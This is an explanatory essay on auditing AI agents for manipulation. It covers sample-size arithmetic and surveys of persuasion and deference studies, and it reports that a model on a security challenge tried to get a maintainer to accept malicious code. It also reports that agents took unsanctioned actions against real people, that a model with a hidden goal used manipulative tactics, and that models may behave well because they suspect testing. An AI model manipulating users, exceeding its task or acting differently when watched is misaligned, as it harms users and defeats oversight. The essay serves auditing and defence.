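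Which effect an auditor measures also matters. The analysts finished by recommending whether a farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme. The agent's assigned preference on that question had an effect of 17 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069). But its preferences on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, according to Herdağdelen and colleagues, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory and should be tested in another study. Still, an agent could largely determine a conclusion by influencing the steps that lead to it, and an auditor who examined only the conclusion could miss this.

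A large effect isn't necessarily a bad one. Someone who changes their mind about a sleeping aid after learning that it causes grogginess has probably been helped. The size of the effect also depends on the comparison group. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiment, that group read one-sided cards, so the result measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. To measure the agent's total influence, an auditor also needs a group that reads balanced information.

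The auditor shouldn't average the results for tactics and effects when they disagree. A manipulative tactic that fails is still a fault in the agent, because the next person may be less alert. If the effect is large but no known tactic appears, the auditor should check the conversations for facts the agent left out, then have the agent argue both sides and measure how much of the effect remains. An audit under the EU's ban always needs evidence about effects, because the ban applies only when significant harm is likely. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause real harm to measure it, so this evidence has to come from low-stakes experiments or actual use.

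### How many people to test

Suppose an agent manipulates 2% of its users. If an auditor tests $n$ users chosen independently, the chance that none of them is among that 2% is $0.98^n$. With 149 users, the chance of including at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{149} \approx 0.951$$

If an agent manipulates 2% of people, an auditor needs to test at least 149 people to have a 95% chance of finding a case. Dividing three by the rate gives a close approximation, in this case 150. If the auditor tests 149 people and finds no manipulation, a rate above 2% is unlikely, but a rate of 1% would not be surprising.

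The calculation holds only if the auditor recognises every case of manipulation. An auditor who recognises only half of them needs 299 users for the same chance of finding one. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations, a test with 149 users will produce one or two false alarms on average, alongside about three real cases, so somebody has to read every flagged conversation.

The test users also have to be independent of one another and representative of the product's users. Ten people holding 149 conversations between them isn't enough, and neither is one simulated user run 149 times. Paid participants from an online panel may include few of the isolated or dependent people an agent is most likely to exploit.

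Some harmful patterns are much rarer than 2%. Anthropic had a model classify about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, and about 1 in 6,000 had severe potential to distort their actions. An auditor would need about 3,900 random conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one of the first kind, and about 18,000 for the second. Staged tests with volunteers would rarely be that large, so auditors would mostly have to look for rare harms in logs.

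#### What an average hides

Finding one case is much easier than measuring the effect. Suppose 10% of people choose a bad option when they use a neutral adviser. The agent being tested raises this to 60% among a susceptible 2% of users and leaves everyone else at 10%. The overall share is then

$$0.98 \times 10\% + 0.02 \times 60\% = 11\%$$

With 149 people using each adviser, the auditor would expect about 15 bad choices with the neutral adviser and 16 with the agent, a difference that chance could easily produce. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

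$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For 10% and 11%, the answer is about 14,750 people in each group.

Even that many might not help, because the agent could also give everyone else slightly better advice. If only 9% of them then chose the bad option, the overall share would be 10.02%, and an auditor who measured the average perfectly would conclude that the agent had almost no effect.

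The same thing happens in the merge example. Each driver loses one second when the car always signals. If the car fakes a steering failure in 2% of merges and signals in the rest, the average loss rises only to 1.04 seconds.

An auditor who knows which people are susceptible can use a much smaller sample. About 20 susceptible people with each adviser would be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 60%. But finding 40 such people in the general population means screening around 2,000, and the auditor has to know which trait to screen for. Even estimating what share of users the agent manipulates takes a large sample. Three cases among 149 users are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 6%, and estimating a 2% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 users.

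### What the large studies measure

A model may be able to manipulate people when its instructions call for it but never do so unprompted. Researchers call the ability to manipulate *capability* and the tendency to do so unprompted *propensity*. Most large studies provide more evidence about capability than about propensity.

AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes two years of research across dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants. In short text conversations, AI systems changed people's views more effectively than human experts did. The institute relies on randomised trials because, as Gausen explains, an automated test can detect a persuasive argument in a reply but can't predict how a particular person will respond to it.

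Most of those participants were probably in one study of political persuasion, carried out with the University of Oxford and other universities. Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* reports that the study included nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 91,000 conversations. In three experiments, the researchers instructed 19 language models to change people's minds. AISI reports that techniques that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An auditor who finds that an update has made a model more persuasive should therefore check its accuracy too, although the result doesn't show that persuasion requires inaccuracy.

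The researchers arranged these conversations, so the results don't show how much the same models influence people in ordinary life. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that it may be harder to turn an ability to persuade into meaningful influence in the real world.

AISI has also studied what models do without instructions to influence anyone. Its RealityTest, released in June 2026, tests whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks, in five languages and in both text and speech. AISI based the test on the ways real users try to find out. It measures how models tend to behave, but covers only one kind of deception.

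Other evidence about unprompted behaviour has come by accident. In the summer of 2026, a model working on a cyber-security challenge for AISI tried to persuade an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code, which was outside its task. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a challenge in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

Google DeepMind's experiments come closer to measuring a tendency when the model has a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. In that condition, 8.8% of its replies contained manipulative tactics, which is a bad sign because its instructions forbade deception. But the researchers supplied the goal, so the figure applies to businesses that give a model something to promote, not to ordinary users asking for help. It also comes only from conversations about public policy, and the effects on participants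 differed between topics and countries. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded significantly differently from those in Britain or the United States.

*How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) examines whether experts make the important decisions themselves or defer to their agents. The agent had instructions to take sides, so the share of decisions that followed its preference, 86%, measures how readily people defer. When analysts had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, the analysts switched sides 60% of the time.

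The study was limited to 50 people and one task with synthetic data, and the researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started. Nearly a third of the participants had at most two years' experience in analysis. The result is more relevant to everyday use because, in a follow-up check, an agent with no assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams use the same model, its default choices could lead them to similar conclusions, and readers might mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

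Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations is the best of these for studying unstaged conversations. It measures only the potential for harm, because the researchers saw only snapshots of people's lives. Users often asked Claude for a verdict or a script, and Claude provided it. An auditor might reasonably call that a failure of care, but it isn't clear that Claude was steering anyone.

| Study | What it measures | Capability or tendency |
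|---|---|---|
| AISI and Oxford, political persuasion | Changes of opinion after talking to a model instructed to persuade | Capability |
| AISI, RealityTest | Whether a system discloses that it is an AI when asked | Tendency, for one kind of deception |
| Akbulut and colleagues, with instructions to manipulate | Tactics, changes of opinion, willingness to act | Capability |
| Akbulut and colleagues, with a hidden goal only | The same | Tendency once somebody supplies a goal |
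| Herdağdelen and colleagues | Whether experts adopt an agent's assigned preference | Capability, and experts' readiness to defer |
| Anthropic, real conversations | Potential to distort beliefs, values or actions | Unprompted behaviour, without confirmed harm |

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, which weakens any conclusion drawn from good behaviour in a staged scenario.

### Who can carry out an audit

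A company can carry out every step of an audit on its own agent, but it has a reason to prefer a good result. Outsiders have less access. Carroll and colleagues note that it is hard to monitor a deployed recommender system without its owner's permission, and that owners rarely give it because the findings could damage their reputation.

Anyone who can use a chatbot can recruit participants, ask them what they want, randomly assign them to groups and contact them again later. But an auditor needs the company's help to read the training signals and hidden instructions, and to search the logs for rare cases.

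An outside auditor can use a roadside camera to record a driverless car cutting in and the next driver braking hard. The camera can also record a car weaving as if its steering had failed, but only the vehicle's own data can show that the steering was working. The affected driver won't have that data and may never learn that they had reason to complain.

Companies can give outsiders access to users' conversations with their AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that three independent groups, including ones at Stanford and Oxford, studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of them. A study of manipulation could use the same kind of access, but the auditor should choose the sample, because a company could otherwise leave out the product or period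 that matters most.

Access also puts users' privacy at risk. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) uses audit logs as an example of a measure that improves accountability but creates privacy risks. Anthropic reduced the risk with a tool that summarized groups of similar conversations, so that no researcher saw a particular person's conversation. But an auditor working from these summaries can't check whether a specific emotional appeal was accurate. Volunteers could donate complete conversations for closer reading, although people who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

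Deleting logs protects privacy but limits what an audit can find. Anthropic keeps Claude conversations for a limited time, so to study changes between late 2024 and late 2025 it had to use conversations that users had rated. Those probably over-represent very good and very bad experiences. Potentially harmful patterns became more common in that sample, but the company couldn't tell whether the model, the users or their rating habits had changed.

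A company therefore has to decide what to keep before anybody suspects a problem. The most useful records are:

- dated versions of the objective, training signals and system prompts, so that an auditor can match a change in behaviour to its cause;
- for a planner, the moves it considered, the reaction it predicted to each, the scores, and what it would have done if the person had refused;
- for a chatbot, the whole conversation and the results of any tools it used, so that an auditor can rerun it with a different kind of user;
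- what the person did, including every refusal and complaint;
- for experiments, each participant's group, their stated aims, their later answers and whether they dropped out.

Companies can keep detailed records for a random sample of ordinary cases and for every case that meets a warning condition. For the merging car, one such condition would be that the car weaved, another driver braked, and the steering system reported no fault. An auditor could then count the faked failures directly, even if they made up a tiny share of merges and barely affected the average delay.
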